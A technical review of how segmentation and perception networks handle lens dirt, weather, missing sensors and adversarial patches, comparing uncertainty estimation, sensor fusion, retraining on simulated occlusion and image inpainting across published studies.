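The study by Rey and colleagues is the closest match to a dirty lens because they damaged only part of each image. They also scored several possible benefits separately. They added random noise to satellite images of French farmland labelled with 18 crop types, affecting about 17.5% of the pixels in an average image. They then compared an ordinary network, an ensemble of five networks, and a "stochastic segmentation network", which adds random variation to its class scores and averages 16 samples. The variation is correlated between pixels, so each sample is a plausible alternative map instead of a scatter of isolated changes.

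On clean images, the ordinary transformer scored 64.8 mIoU, the stochastic network 65.4 and the ensemble 66.2. When the researchers added patches of noise with a quarter of the data's normal variation, the ordinary network fell to 59.8 and the stochastic one to 59.7. The ensemble held up better than either. These scores cover the whole image, so they don't separate errors inside the noisy patches from errors around them.

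**Finding errors.** On clean images, the ensemble was no better than the ordinary network at detecting its own errors. The best signal of an error was one minus the highest class probability, which any network can provide without extra computation. Disagreement between the ensemble's members was a poor signal. Architecture mattered far more than the uncertainty method, and the transformer did clearly better than two older designs.

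**Finding the damage.** Entropy was the better signal here, and the ensemble did best on the farmland images. On a second dataset, a worldwide collection of forest images, the ensemble came last of the three. In one example, noise over a uniform area stood out clearly on the uncertainty map, while noise over an area with many small patches was impossible to make out. Mud over plain road may therefore be easier to detect than mud over a crowded pavement. (The score for this task is also somewhat generous, because it ignores false alarms on clean pixels that the network had mislabelled.)

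Ensembles gave the best results on clean images when the system could leave uncertain pixels unlabeled, mainly because their labels were already better before any pixels were rejected. The stochastic network came second with only 1% more parameters than the ordinary network, while the ensemble had five times as many.

Training the networks on noise as strong as the test noise recovered the lost accuracy, but it also made them about as certain on noisy pixels as on clean ones. The uncertainty map revealed the damage only when the test noise was much stronger than the training noise. If dirt behaves the same way, the uncertainty map of a network trained to handle dirt will no longer show where the dirt is, and the system will need a separate detector.

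Average uncertainty over an image correlated strongly with the image's mIoU, but uncertainty was only moderately useful for picking out individual wrong pixels. An operator could use the average to decide which of several thousand cameras to check first.

### Rain, fog and a foundation model

In a comparison published in July 2026, Landgraf and colleagues adapted SAM2, a large network pretrained for general segmentation, to Cityscapes street scenes. They then tested it on versions of Cityscapes with artificial rain and fog. This shows how the methods behave when image quality drops, but it doesn't test occlusion, because weather affects the whole image.

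Besides dropout and an evidential network, they also tested a "sub-ensemble" and test-time augmentation. The sub-ensemble has ten output stages that share one SAM2 encoder. Test-time augmentation averages the predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of the image. Each group of three figures below is for clear, rainy and foggy images, in that order. "Errors flagged" is the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty was above the image's median.

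| Method | mIoU (%) | Calibration error (%) | Errors flagged (%) | Time, clear images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.6 / 46.7 / 54.0 | 1.0 / 5.1 / 3.1 | 76 / 81 / 80 | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8 / 49.0 / 56.5 | 1.8 / 0.8 / 7.5 | 81 / 84 / 77 | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.1 / 49.4 / 54.5 | 1.3 / 5.3 / 5.7 | 80 / 78 / 81 | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4 / 45.7 / 51.1 | 0.7 / 7.1 / 4.8 | 92 / 83 / 89 | 315 ms |
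| Evidential network | 70.8 / 40.9 / 51.0 | 5.0 / 12.2 / 14.3 | 51 / 75 / 67 | 73 ms |

None of the uncertainty-aware methods came close to restoring the accuracy lost in rain or fog. Rain lowered the ordinary network's mIoU by 29.8 points. Dropout, the best method in rain, recovered 2.7 of those points, or about 9%, assuming that the clear and rainy images are otherwise comparable. In fog, test-time augmentation recovered 2.6 of the 22.6 points lost, or about 11%.

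The sub-ensemble was the best at flagging errors on clear and foggy images, but its labels were worse than the ordinary network's in all three conditions. The labels may be worse partly because each batch of training images updated only one of the ten output stages, so each stage was trained on about a tenth of the batches. A full ensemble doesn't have this limitation, and in Rey and colleagues' tests it always raised mIoU on clean images.

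Calibration didn't improve consistently either. Test-time augmentation reduced the calibration error from 5.1% to 0.8% in rain but raised it from 3.1% to 7.5% in fog. The improvement in rain therefore didn't carry over to fog, and results in mud could differ from both.

The evidential network did worst on every measure except speed. On clear images it caught 51% of the errors, barely more than flagging pixels at random, which would catch about 50% because half of all pixels are above the median.

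Dropout is also slower. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.8 metres while the ordinary network processes a clear image, and 9 metres during the ten dropout passes. Faster hardware would shorten both distances, but dropout would still take about eleven times as long.

### Working out what a sensor can see

An uncertainty method can also help estimate which areas are hidden. Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, trained a segmentation network to map the area that a vehicle's LiDAR can see, rather than areas hidden behind walls and other vehicles. The attacker fires laser pulses to create up to 150 false points in the scan. These attacks reduced the precision of conventional geometric methods by 18% to 60%, because those methods treat every point as real.

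Training the network on attacked scans solved most of the problem, and adding Monte Carlo dropout didn't improve accuracy further. The researchers trained on each of three datasets and tested each network on all three, for nine comparisons. Dropout lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) in six comparisons and raised it in three. The average F1 score was 0.83 both with and without dropout.

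Dropout was more useful as an alarm. The uncertainty of a network trained only on clean scans rose sharply when it received an attacked one. The map it produced was still wrong, but the warning lets the vehicle check its other sensors. Hallyburton and colleagues show this only in example pictures and report no detection rate, so we don't know how many attacks would go unnoticed or how many clean scans would cause an alarm. The attack also adds false points to the scan, whereas mud removes information.

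### Letting the other sensors outvote the camera

The largest gains in accuracy come from systems with several sensors. Deregnaucourt, Laghmara and colleagues, in *A Conflict-Guided Evidential Multimodal Fusion for Semantic Segmentation*, give each sensor its own network and combine the results pixel by pixel. Each network divides a total support of 1 among the classes and an extra option, "any class", which represents ignorance. The method then works as follows:

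1. For each pair of sensors, measure how much their support differs. This is their conflict.
2. Average each sensor's conflicts with the others to get c, and calculate its reliability, α = √(1 − c²).
3. Multiply the sensor's support for every class by α, and move the rest to "any class".
4. Combine the sensors. The support for a class is the product, over all sensors, of (support for that class + support for "any class"), minus the product of all the "any class" values. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

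Suppose there are 20 classes. A muddy camera assigns all its support to car, while two other sensors each assign 0.9 to road and 0.1 to "any class". Without steps 1 to 3, car gets 100% of the combined support. The camera assigns zero to both road and "any class", so the product for road is zero however strongly the other two sensors support it. With discounting, the camera has a reliability of 0.50 and the other sensors have 0.90, and road gets 93% of the combined support.

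This kind of discounting needs no mask or extra training, but it needs at least three sensors, because two disagreeing sensors conflict with each other equally and would get the same discount.

Deregnaucourt and colleagues tested the method on two datasets by replacing a sensor's whole image with zeros. One dataset contains colour, near-infrared and two kinds of polarisation images of outdoor scenes, labelled by material, such as asphalt or glass. The other contains colour camera, depth, event camera and LiDAR data from simulated driving scenes. The table gives mIoU for the convolutional version of their method and for CMNeXt, which merges the sensors' features midway through one network.

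| Dataset and missing sensor | CMNeXt | Separate networks, no discounting | Separate networks, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, none | 51.5 | 46.2 | 45.7 |
| Materials, colour camera | 5.1 | 21.6 | 41.7 |
| Driving, none | 53.0 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Driving, colour camera | 40.4 | 42.8 | 40.4 |
| Driving, depth | 20.5 | 1.1 | 22.8 |

When the colour camera failed, discounting raised mIoU by 20 points on the materials dataset but lowered it by 2.4 points on the driving dataset, where it helped only when the depth sensor failed. This is probably because the combined system relied mainly on colour for materials and on depth for driving. Discounting protects against the loss of the dominant sensor, so it helps with a blocked camera only when the camera is that sensor. It was also less accurate when every sensor worked, scoring about 6 points below CMNeXt on both datasets.

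Combining sensors can reduce accuracy when the correct sensor is outvoted. On the materials dataset, near-infrared was the only sensor that could detect human bodies by itself, with an IoU of 14%. Adding one other sensor raised the IoU to 16–21%, but using all four lowered it to 5% because the other three gave the same wrong answer. These scores are all low and come from a small dataset, but detecting people matters more for a car than detecting any other class.

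All the scores measure accuracy, not calibration or error detection, and they come from tests where sensors fail completely. For partial blockage, Deregnaucourt and colleagues show only an example, a partly blackened colour image that barely affected their method's output. The method processes each pixel separately, so it should suit partial blockages, and a proper test would be easy to run.

#### Robust compared with what?

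In *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*, Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024) tested a simpler kind of ensemble. They trained one model per data source, such as satellite radar or weather records, and averaged the predictions from whichever sources were available. The tasks were identifying crops and estimating vegetation moisture and air pollution, not segmenting images.

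This ensemble was among the most robust methods when sources were missing. But the robustness score compares each model only with itself:

score = exp(1 − error with missing sources / error with all sources), up to a maximum of 1

A model whose error rises from 10 to 20 scores 0.37, while one whose error stays at 30 gets a perfect 1 despite having a higher error in both situations.

That weakness matters here because the ensemble was less accurate with complete data. On crops its F1 score was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a single model that took all the sources together. On air pollution it explained 31% of the variation, compared with 92%. If a model gains little from combining sources, removing one won't reduce its accuracy much. Mena and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the robustness comes from models that adapt and how much from models that already ignored the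 missing source. They didn't measure uncertainty, so the study provides no evidence on calibration or error detection.

### Can an attacker fake confidence?

A system that relies on uncertainty to reject bad labels gives an attacker a new target. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish over-confidence attacks, which make the system accept labels it should question, from under-confidence attacks, which make it reject good ones. In both, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image x, no larger than ε at any pixel, that solves

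min over δ of γ·U(x + δ)

where U is the uncertainty and γ is 1 to lower it or −1 to raise it. The labels don't have to change.

In earlier work on image classification, one defence rejected 96% of attacked images because their dropout variance was high, and wrongly rejected 1% of normal images. A later attack that also reduced the variance got past this defence 98% of the time, though it needed unusually large changes to the image.

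Ledda and colleagues tested over-confidence attacks on small photographs, changing each brightness value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Dropout and a five-network ensemble started with similar uncertainty, but the attacks reduced the variance to around one ten-thousandth for dropout and one millionth for the ensemble, the least robust method they tested. For segmentation, the researchers pushed every pixel's prediction towards the most common class, usually "background". In their examples, this removed most of the uncertainty, even along the edges of objects, where it is normally high.

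#### Two replies

Training a network to resist ordinary attacks may also protect its uncertainty estimates. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues measured the range over which an attacker could shift a segmentation network's average entropy. The range was 2.64 nats, out of a possible 3.04, for an ordinary network and 0.25 nats for one trained on attacked images. The two networks had different architectures, so training may not explain the whole difference, and the measure covers only entropy.

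The same researchers explain why such training helps, using a simplified case with two classes. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can move the network's output by β, the best output for the network is

z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, this is 0.74. Training against attacks therefore makes a network less confident than it should be on normal images. This gives an attacker less false confidence to exploit, but the system will also leave more correct labels blank.

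The other approach is to use uncertainty to detect the attack. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) found in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* that attacked street scenes produced unusual patterns of entropy. Their detectors use these patterns, need no changes to the segmentation network, and averaged 89% accuracy across attacks and networks. If the errors are evenly divided between clean and attacked frames, about one clean frame in ten would raise an alarm, which is far too many for a camera that is rarely attacked. The defence also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to imitate normal entropy, much as earlier attackers learned to reduce dropout variance.

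*Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (2023) proposes a Bayesian network that uses the range of its repeated estimates to flag individual pixels as part of an adversarial patch. Flagging individual pixels would be more useful for a mark on a lens, because the system could keep the rest of the image.

Ledda and colleagues' attacks alter pixels individually after capture, so they are probably more effective than a blurred sticker on the lens would be. An under-confidence attack is much easier to carry out physically, because a handful of mud is enough to make the model uncertain about much of the view.

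## Does retraining on occluded images recover the lost accuracy?

Retraining can recover more than half of the lost accuracy when the test images have the same kind of simulated dirt as the training images. In the main experiment on soiled lenses, from 2019, it recovered about 61%, far more than the uncertainty-aware methods did in their tests. However, the evidence that this improvement carries over to real mud is weak, and the retrained network did worse on clean images. Few if any studies from 2025 or 2026 repeat the experiment, and the newer work mostly concerns missing cameras, weather or image classification.

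### How the training works

Engineers usually simulate the dirt, because nobody can label what a real splash hides. Each training step works like this:

1. Take a clean image x whose pixels already have correct labels.
2. Choose a mask m at random, including its position, size and opacity, and an appearance o for the obstruction.
3. Combine them with the occlusion equation, x' = (1 − m)x + m·o.
4. Decide which labels the network should aim for behind the mark.
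5. Run the network on x', calculate the loss, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

The loss is usually cross-entropy. Over N scored pixels,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i(y_i)

where p_i(y_i) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y_i at pixel i. A pixel adds 0.11 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1.

Whatever the choice in step 4, the network learns to label the visible pixels despite the mark. The choice determines what it learns about the rest:

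| Label behind the mark | What the network learns there | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| True label | To guess the hidden class from the surroundings | The guesses look like ordinary labels |
| Ignored | Nothing, because these pixels don't affect the loss | The labels there are arbitrary |
| A separate class, "blocked" | To find the obstruction | No guess about the scene, and translucent dirt needs a cut-off |

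A network trained with true labels learns how likely each class is at a hidden pixel. In the earlier example, the hidden pixel is road 70% of the time and sidewalk 30%. If the network gives road a probability of q, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is smallest, 0.61, at q = 0.7 and rises to 0.93 at q = 0.95. Training therefore penalizes overconfidence, but it cannot raise accuracy on such pixels above 70%.

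That argument depends on unlimited training data. With a limited set, a network can memorise that one street had a pedestrian behind the splash, which doesn't help it on other streets. *IPF-RDA* (2025) describes a related problem in image classification, where deleting random parts of an image can remove the labelled object.

Segmentation training commonly ignores the hidden pixels. *ShadowCast* (2026), a method for adding artificial shadows to satellite images, lists typical settings for CutOut, which blacks out five to ten squares, each 16 or 32 pixels wide, and labels their pixels 255 so that they are left out of the loss. Even ten of the larger squares cover only 4% of an image 512 pixels square, so this is closer to a few specks than to a smear. A related technique, Random Erasing, removes a single rectangle covering 5% to 20% of the image. *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance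 via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025) also ignores the labels under erased rectangles.

The mask can be placed more often in some parts of the image than in others. *CA-Cut* (2025), a training method for robots that drive between rows of crops, concentrates the erased patches around the features the robot steers by. A car maker could likewise put more of the simulated mud where pedestrians tend to appear.

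### The 2019 lens-soiling experiment

*Let's Get Dirty* made 10,000 pairs of clean and soiled images from WoodScape's car cameras. It used CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn clean images into soiled ones without matched examples, and a second network to locate the dirt in each generated image. It then softened the dirt's edges and blended the dirt into the clean image with the occlusion equation. It trained one copy of the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ on clean images and another on soiled ones, and repeated the experiment on Cityscapes. The figures are mIoU in percent.

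| Trained on | WoodScape, clean test | WoodScape, soiled test | Cityscapes, clean test | Cityscapes, soiled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 56.6 | 34.8 | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Soiled images | 52.1 | 48.2 | 35.5 | 38.0 |

On WoodScape, soiling cost the clean-trained network 21.8 points. The paper reports that training on soiled images limits the degradation to 16.1%, but doesn't explain that figure. It matches (56.6 − 48.2) / 52.1, which takes the drop from the clean-trained network's score and divides it by the soiled-trained network's score. That makes it a relative loss, so it isn't comparable with the 21.8, which is in points. Measured consistently against the original 56.6, the loss shrinks from 21.8 points to 8.4, or from 38.5% to 14.8%. The share recovered is

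(48.2 − 34.8) / (56.6 − 34.8) = 13.4 / 21.8 = 61%

The same calculation for Cityscapes gives 99%, which is probably too high. The clean score of 38.1% is about half what DeepLabV3+ reaches on Cityscapes in other studies, so these networks were far from fully trained. The network trained on soiled images even did better on soiled images than on clean ones.

It is also unclear which pixels the retrained network labels better. According to one passage, the true labels behind the dirt let the network learn to fill in the hidden area. According to another, the clean score is lower because the soiled data has an additional class, treated as "unknown". The 61% is mostly a recovery of visible labels if the scores leave out the hidden pixels, but if they include them, an unknown part of it comes from better guesses about the hidden area.

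#### How dirty does the lens have to be?

Training on soiled images cost 4.5 points on clean WoodScape images. If the lens is dirty for a share s of the time, the soiled-trained network has the higher average score only when

13.4s > 4.5(1 − s)

which means that s must be above 25%. On Cityscapes the threshold is 19%. Most cars' lenses are presumably clean more often than that, so replacing the ordinary network outright would be a poor trade on average, though it could still be worthwhile if errors on dirty images are much more dangerous.

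The soiled-trained network learned from soiled images alone, so adding clean images to its training set might preserve more of the clean accuracy. A car could also avoid the trade-off by keeping both networks and using a dirt detector to switch between them. With a perfect detector, this setup would score 56.6% on clean images and 48.2% on soiled ones.

### Scoring the blocked region by itself

In *Breaking the Ice*, MacMillan, Scott and colleagues (2024) scored the blocked region separately, avoiding the uncertainty about which pixels improved. They labelled about 950 images from a camera on a Canadian icebreaker, with classes such as water, ice floe and iceberg. Water often lands on the lens, so they trained their networks on images with random rectangles replaced by a flat colour or a blur.

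For the test, the team blurred a square covering 15% of every other image. Light occlusion left some detail visible, and heavy occlusion left almost none. UPerNet labels one image at a time, while their own network, UPerFlow, uses two frames of video. Scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

| Occlusion | UPerNet, whole image | UPerNet, blocked region | UPerFlow, whole image | UPerFlow, blocked region |
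|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838 | – | 0.844 | – |
| Light | 0.829 | 0.657 | 0.837 | 0.727 |
| Heavy | 0.819 | 0.535 | 0.835 | 0.736 |

From the whole-image scores, UPerNet appears to shrug off heavy occlusion, losing only 0.019. Inside the blocked region, its score is just 0.535.

Simple arithmetic explains the contrast. If the whole-image score covers every test image, the blocked squares make up 15% of half the images, or 7.5% of all pixels. UPerNet labelled 94.6% of pixels correctly on clean images and 81.8% inside the heavily blurred squares. If the blur caused no errors anywhere else, overall accuracy would be

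0.925 × 94.6% + 0.075 × 81.8% = 93.6%

The reported figure is 93.5%. The whole-image score therefore understates the damage behind the blur, where nearly all the extra errors seem to lie. This is encouraging for the visible pixels, but MacMillan and colleagues didn't test a network trained without the artificial occlusions, so we can't tell from their study how much of this result is due to the training.

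Accuracy inside the squares fell by much less than mIoU did because mIoU gives rare classes equal weight. UPerNet tended to predict icebergs behind heavy blur, even when none were nearby. Icebergs take up few pixels in the dataset, but they are the most important class for a ship.

#### What a second frame adds

UPerFlow estimates optical flow, which is how far and in what direction each part of the picture has moved between two frames. It uses the flow to combine features from both frames, so if one frame shows what the other hides, the network can use that view instead of inferring what is hidden. Its score in the blocked region was about the same under heavy and light occlusion, which suggests that it relied mainly on the other frame.

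The test made this easier than it would be at sea, because only one frame of each pair had a blurred square, while a real drop blocks the same part of both frames. If the drop is 200 pixels wide and the scene moves 5 pixels per frame, the area behind its centre may have been hidden for 20 frames, and uncovering everything behind the drop takes 40. Two neighbouring frames would reveal only a strip 5 pixels wide.

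MacMillan and colleagues also ran both networks on video with real drops on the lens. UPerNet's labels behind the drops were nearly random despite its training, while UPerFlow's looked reasonable. There were only a few examples, and they were unlabelled, so there are no scores. Still, UPerNet's failure suggests that training on simulated rectangles may not prepare a network for real drops.

### Training with missing cameras

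A multi-camera robotaxi's vision network can be prepared for the loss of a camera by randomly leaving out images during training. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, did this with a network that turns six nuScenes camera views into a bird's-eye-view map, and it became more accurate when cameras were missing at test time. Even with all six cameras working, the best network was one trained with a random camera missing from every example. Philion and Fidler suggest that the missing images forced it to learn how the cameras' views relate to each other.

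Retraining therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy on clean data. But neighbouring views overlap only slightly, so losing a camera leaves part of the street unseen. When Philion and Fidler removed the front camera, the network extended the road ahead and drew a whole car when only its corner was visible in another view. Such guesses can be useful, but they don't work for a pedestrian outside every camera's view.

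#### A 2026 test with two cameras

John and Chung (2026), in *Semantically Disentangled Attention for Multi-Camera Road Segmentation under Missing Camera Conditions*, used a racing car with two forward-facing cameras. Their network labels the road in both views, even when one camera is missing. They compared it with four simpler networks, all trained on examples with a missing camera. The table gives road IoU in percent for the best of the four and for their network.

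| Network | Both cameras working | Working camera's view, other missing | Missing camera's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple network | 92.8 | 93.3 | 18.3 |
| New design | 92.8 | 93.7 | 78.5 |

Losing one camera didn't make the labels for the other view less accurate. For the missing view, all four simple networks scored an IoU of 18.31%. Four different designs are unlikely to agree to two decimal places unless they all give the same trivial answer, most likely "road" for every pixel. The IoU would then equal the share of the view that is actually road.

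That answer would be dangerous for a car. It may also result from training that ignores hidden labels. A network penalised for errors in the missing view should at least have learned the usual shape of the track, so these four networks were probably never penalised for such errors.

The new design also did not use the missing view's labels in the training stage that simulated failures. It had learned the relationship between the views earlier, with both cameras working, partly by reconstructing each camera's features from the other's. This is an alternative to training directly on hidden labels, provided the views overlap enough.

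The result may not transfer well to city streets. The dataset has only 606 pairs of small images, and John and Chung split them at random, so near-identical frames may appear in both the training and test sets. The task has two classes, road and everything else, and the failed camera is always known.

### Training against the worst rectangle

Random masks prepare a network for accidents. To prepare it for an attacker, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained classifiers on the most harmful rectangle they could find for each image. Their aim was to solve

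min over w of the average over x of [max over r of L(f_w(x_r), y)]

where w stands for the network's weights, x_r is image x with rectangle r on it, and y is the correct label. Searching every position and pattern would take too long. They first slid a grey rectangle over the image to find the position with the highest loss, then adjusted the pixels inside it to raise the loss further. The network trained on the result.

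Simulated stickers on stop signs reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 25%. Retraining on images occluded by a rectangle raised accuracy under attack to 90.5%. Standard adversarial training, which allows small changes to every pixel, reached only 42.5%, so it helps to train on the right kind of attack. The occlusion training also lowered accuracy on the full set of clean traffic signs from 98.7% to 92.5%. A quicker search for the rectangle's position made this loss smaller but gave less protection, with 95.8% accuracy on clean signs and 84% under attack.

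The protection also has a size limit. In a face-recognition test with ten people, Wu and colleagues trained on rectangles covering 10% of the image, then attacked with patches of various sizes:

| Patch size, share of image | Ordinary network | Trained on 10% rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 98% |
| 15% | 19% | 97% |
| 20% | 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 6% | 24% |

The trained network coped with patches 50% larger than those it had trained on, but it was wrong about 75% of the time when patches covered a quarter of the image. An attacker could therefore undo most of the benefit by using a larger sticker.

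More recently, *ARMOR* (2026) introduced a training method for detectors that find cars from above and tested it with a printed patch on the roof of a real car. An undefended detector gave the car a confidence score of 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a fine-tuned detector and 0.75 for one trained with *ARMOR*.

How much retraining helps also depends on whether the attacker designs the patch before or after it. *IPG* (2025), a method for generating training patches, tests both the patches used in training and new ones designed against the retrained detector. The second test is the realistic one if the attacker can get a copy of that detector. In the scratched-lens study described earlier, retraining failed because the attacker designed a new attack against the retrained network.

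All of these patches were on objects in the scene, and none of the networks performed segmentation. The training method could also work for lens marks if the search were limited to marks that the camera's optics allow.

### Dirt the network hasn't seen

Simulated dirt appears to work better as a supplement to real dirt in training data than as a replacement. Non-experts couldn't tell *Let's Get Dirty*'s generated images from real ones, but a network trained to find dirt in the generated images scored only 47% on real ones, while one trained on the same number of real images scored 74%. Training on both raised the score to 92%, compared with 78% for real images plus ordinary variations such as flips and contrast changes. These scores are for finding the dirt, not for labelling the street behind it.

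Yoon and colleagues retrained a network that outlines growths in the bowel, using heavily varied images that may not have included any with blocked regions. When real drops of blood were in front of the two comparison metalenses, the network still distorted outlines and sometimes reproduced the shape of the drop in its output.

*Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) added synthetic rain and wet surfaces to about 9% of the Cityscapes training images and tested on real bad-weather scenes. The biggest gains were mainly in ground classes such as road and sidewalk, while the mIoU of SegFormer-B2 hardly changed. No version of the rainy training consistently improved detection of cars, people and other objects without reducing accuracy on ordinary Cityscapes images. If mud behaves similarly, retraining will improve road segmentation more than pedestrian detection.

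#### Making new dirt look familiar

A system could also edit the image so that the obstruction looks like those it was trained on. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) did this in *OASIC* for a classifier that distinguishes 196 car models. Leaves and rubble in front of a car lowered accuracy more than plain grey shapes of the same size, because the network responded to their texture. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on cars partly covered by grey shapes, and at test time they detected whatever was blocking the car and painted it grey in the image.

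They also found that no single network was best at every level of coverage. For example, a network trained on images with up to 40% covered tended to do best when about 40% of the test image was covered. Their system therefore estimates the coverage and picks the matching network.

Each method's score is the area under its curve of accuracy against coverage. Training directly on images with vegetation gained 5.2 points over training on clean images. Painting the obstruction grey and picking the matching network gained a further 18.5 points. Training on the right obstruction therefore helped much less than removing its distracting texture.

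This makes the result depend on the dirt detector, which is least reliable under heavy occlusion, when it is needed most. With vegetation over 20% of the image, the detector gave a random covered pixel a higher dirt score than a random clear one 96% of the time. At 80% coverage this fell to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The detector also compares each image with clean pictures of cars, and street scenes vary far more.

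#### From black images to frozen ones

Training that works against one kind of camera failure can fail against another. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms controlled by a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They blacked out one camera in 20% of the training examples. This raised the robot's success rate with the scene camera black from about 22% to 95%.

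The same training also helped when a camera's picture froze, which can happen when its software crashes. Success rose from 2.7% to 53% with the scene camera frozen, and from 0% to 30% with the camera on the robot's wrist frozen. The skill partly transferred even though a frozen picture looks normal. But in one condition, the retrained robot spent 10% of its time touching things it shouldn't, up from 6%, though it exceeded its joints' speed limits less often. Retraining can therefore create new dangers that the success rate doesn't measure, and the same could be true for a car.

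For lenses, the equivalent test would be to train on one kind of mark and test on another. *Occluded nuScenes*, the dataset from Kumar and colleagues, adds simulated dirt, water, scratches and soiling patterns to the same scenes. The test would therefore need no new data, but both the training and test marks would be simulated.

### Does retraining make the guesses too confident?

In theory, a network trained with true labels for what is behind the marks outputs probabilities that match how often each object is there. Suppose a pedestrian stands behind a certain patch of mud in 2% of scenes, with nothing visible to give them away. The ideal network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 2% and labels the patch as road, so it is right 98% of the time but misses every pedestrian. Software could still slow the car down if it used the probabilities rather than only the labels, which show an empty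 road.

In practice, the network's odds may be unreliable. *Let's Get Dirty* describes labels for areas hidden by dirt as prone to overfitting, meaning that the network fits the training images too closely. Another example is UPerNet, which predicted icebergs that weren't there. When Rey and colleagues trained networks on noisy satellite images, the predictions became almost as confident for noisy pixels as for clean ones.

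CutMix, a popular training technique, might help with this. It cuts a rectangle from one training image and pastes it, with its labels, into another. The pasted piece hides part of the scene and breaks up the usual context, but every pixel is still correctly labeled with what is visible there. CutMix should therefore teach a network to depend less on the surroundings, without teaching it to guess what is hidden.

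Landgraf and Ulrich, in *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, presented in July 2026, trained six networks on Cityscapes with and without CutMix. These are the averages over the six:

| | Without CutMix | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU, clear images | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| mIoU, densest fog | 58.5% | 58.6% |
| Calibration error, densest fog | 8.8% | 6.5% |

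CutMix barely changed the labels, but it reduced the calibration error in the densest fog for all six networks. On clear images, five of the six also became better at flagging their own errors. Landgraf and Ulrich attribute the exception, the largest SegFormer, to an unlucky choice of saved version. The study doesn't include blocked lenses, and fog leaves some evidence at most pixels, so the improvement may not extend to guesses about pixels covered by opaque mud.

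A more direct solution is to give the network a second output that estimates the mask m. The simulation already supplies the correct mask for every training image, so this needs no extra labelling. The network could then label the visible pixels, predict labels for the occluded ones, and mark which pixels are occluded. The estimated mask would be reliable only to the extent that the simulated dirt resembles real dirt, so the network would need testing on real mud before a car could depend on it.

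## Can the missing part of the image be filled in?

A system can repair the image and pass it to the same network instead of retraining the network. The best repairs in recent tests copied pixels from an earlier clean frame, but they work only if the view has changed little since then. Repairs based on the blocked image alone usually make it look more like the unobstructed image. But they can't reveal what was behind an opaque mark, and some have made an object detector perform worse than it did with no repair.

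### Where the new pixels come from

| Source | What it adds | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pixels | Colours and edges that continue from around the gap | Erases anything that was entirely inside the gap |
| A generative model | Knowledge of what scenes usually look like | Invents plausible objects and omits real ones |
| An earlier clean frame | A real view of this scene | Shows objects where they used to be, and misses new arrivals |

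Two classical methods, Telea and Navier-Stokes inpainting, fill a gap by spreading colours inwards from its edge. LaMa is a neural network designed to fill large gaps. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, creates new content to fit the surroundings and a written description of the scene. *Let's See Clearly* (2021), which presents a method for removing lens dirt from video, warns that completed regions can look plausible and still differ greatly from the real scene. Its method uses neighbouring frames from a moving camera.

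Restoring many dirty images means recovering the scene in some places and guessing it in others. All the photographs that Li and Cao took through dirty glass contain partly blocked areas, and those with thick dirt also contain fully blocked ones.

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what a guess can achieve. Let y be the true class of a hidden pixel, x the blocked image, and z a repaired image calculated from x. Then

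I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I measures how much the image reveals about the class. Repainting the image therefore can't raise the best possible accuracy described earlier. An earlier frame can, because it isn't calculated from x.

Repainting may still help a real network, because real networks fall short of the best possible accuracy. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) proved for a simplified two-class problem that, with any finite number of training examples, some form of preprocessing reduces a classifier's errors. They also consider it obvious that preprocessing helps a fixed network when it makes unfamiliar images look more like the training images. Painting road over a black square could therefore stop the network from mislabelling the pixels around it, even if the painted road is wrong.

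### REVIVE's five kinds of vandalism

*REVIVE*, published in July 2026, tests all three sources on the same images. Its assumed attacker, described earlier, can only cover one lens. The system works in five steps:

1. A network decides whether the frame is blocked.
2. A second network identifies one of five patterns.
3. A third network draws a mask of the blocked pixels.
4. A repair method, chosen according to the pattern, fills them in.
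5. A quality gate accepts the repair or rejects it and raises a warning.

The five patterns are scattered specks (like spray-paint splatter), a central square (a sticker or tape), a band across the top (paint or a cover), a band across the bottom (mud), and squares placed in particular regions to hide particular objects. The researchers simulated all five by using a program to draw them onto images from the BDD100K driving dataset, covering 10% to 30% of each image.

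They then ran the detector YOLOv8 on 500 pairs of clean and blocked images, 100 for each pattern. They treated its detections on the clean images as correct, so recall here is the share of those detections it makes again.

| Repair | Similarity to clean image (SSIM) | Recall | False detections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.588 | 193 | – |
| Median filter | 0.660 | 0.214 | 520 | 0.3 ms |
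| Telea | 0.849 | 0.607 | 182 | 8 ms |
| Navier-Stokes | 0.848 | 0.606 | 169 | 8 ms |
| LaMa | 0.845 | 0.667 | 124 | 170 ms |
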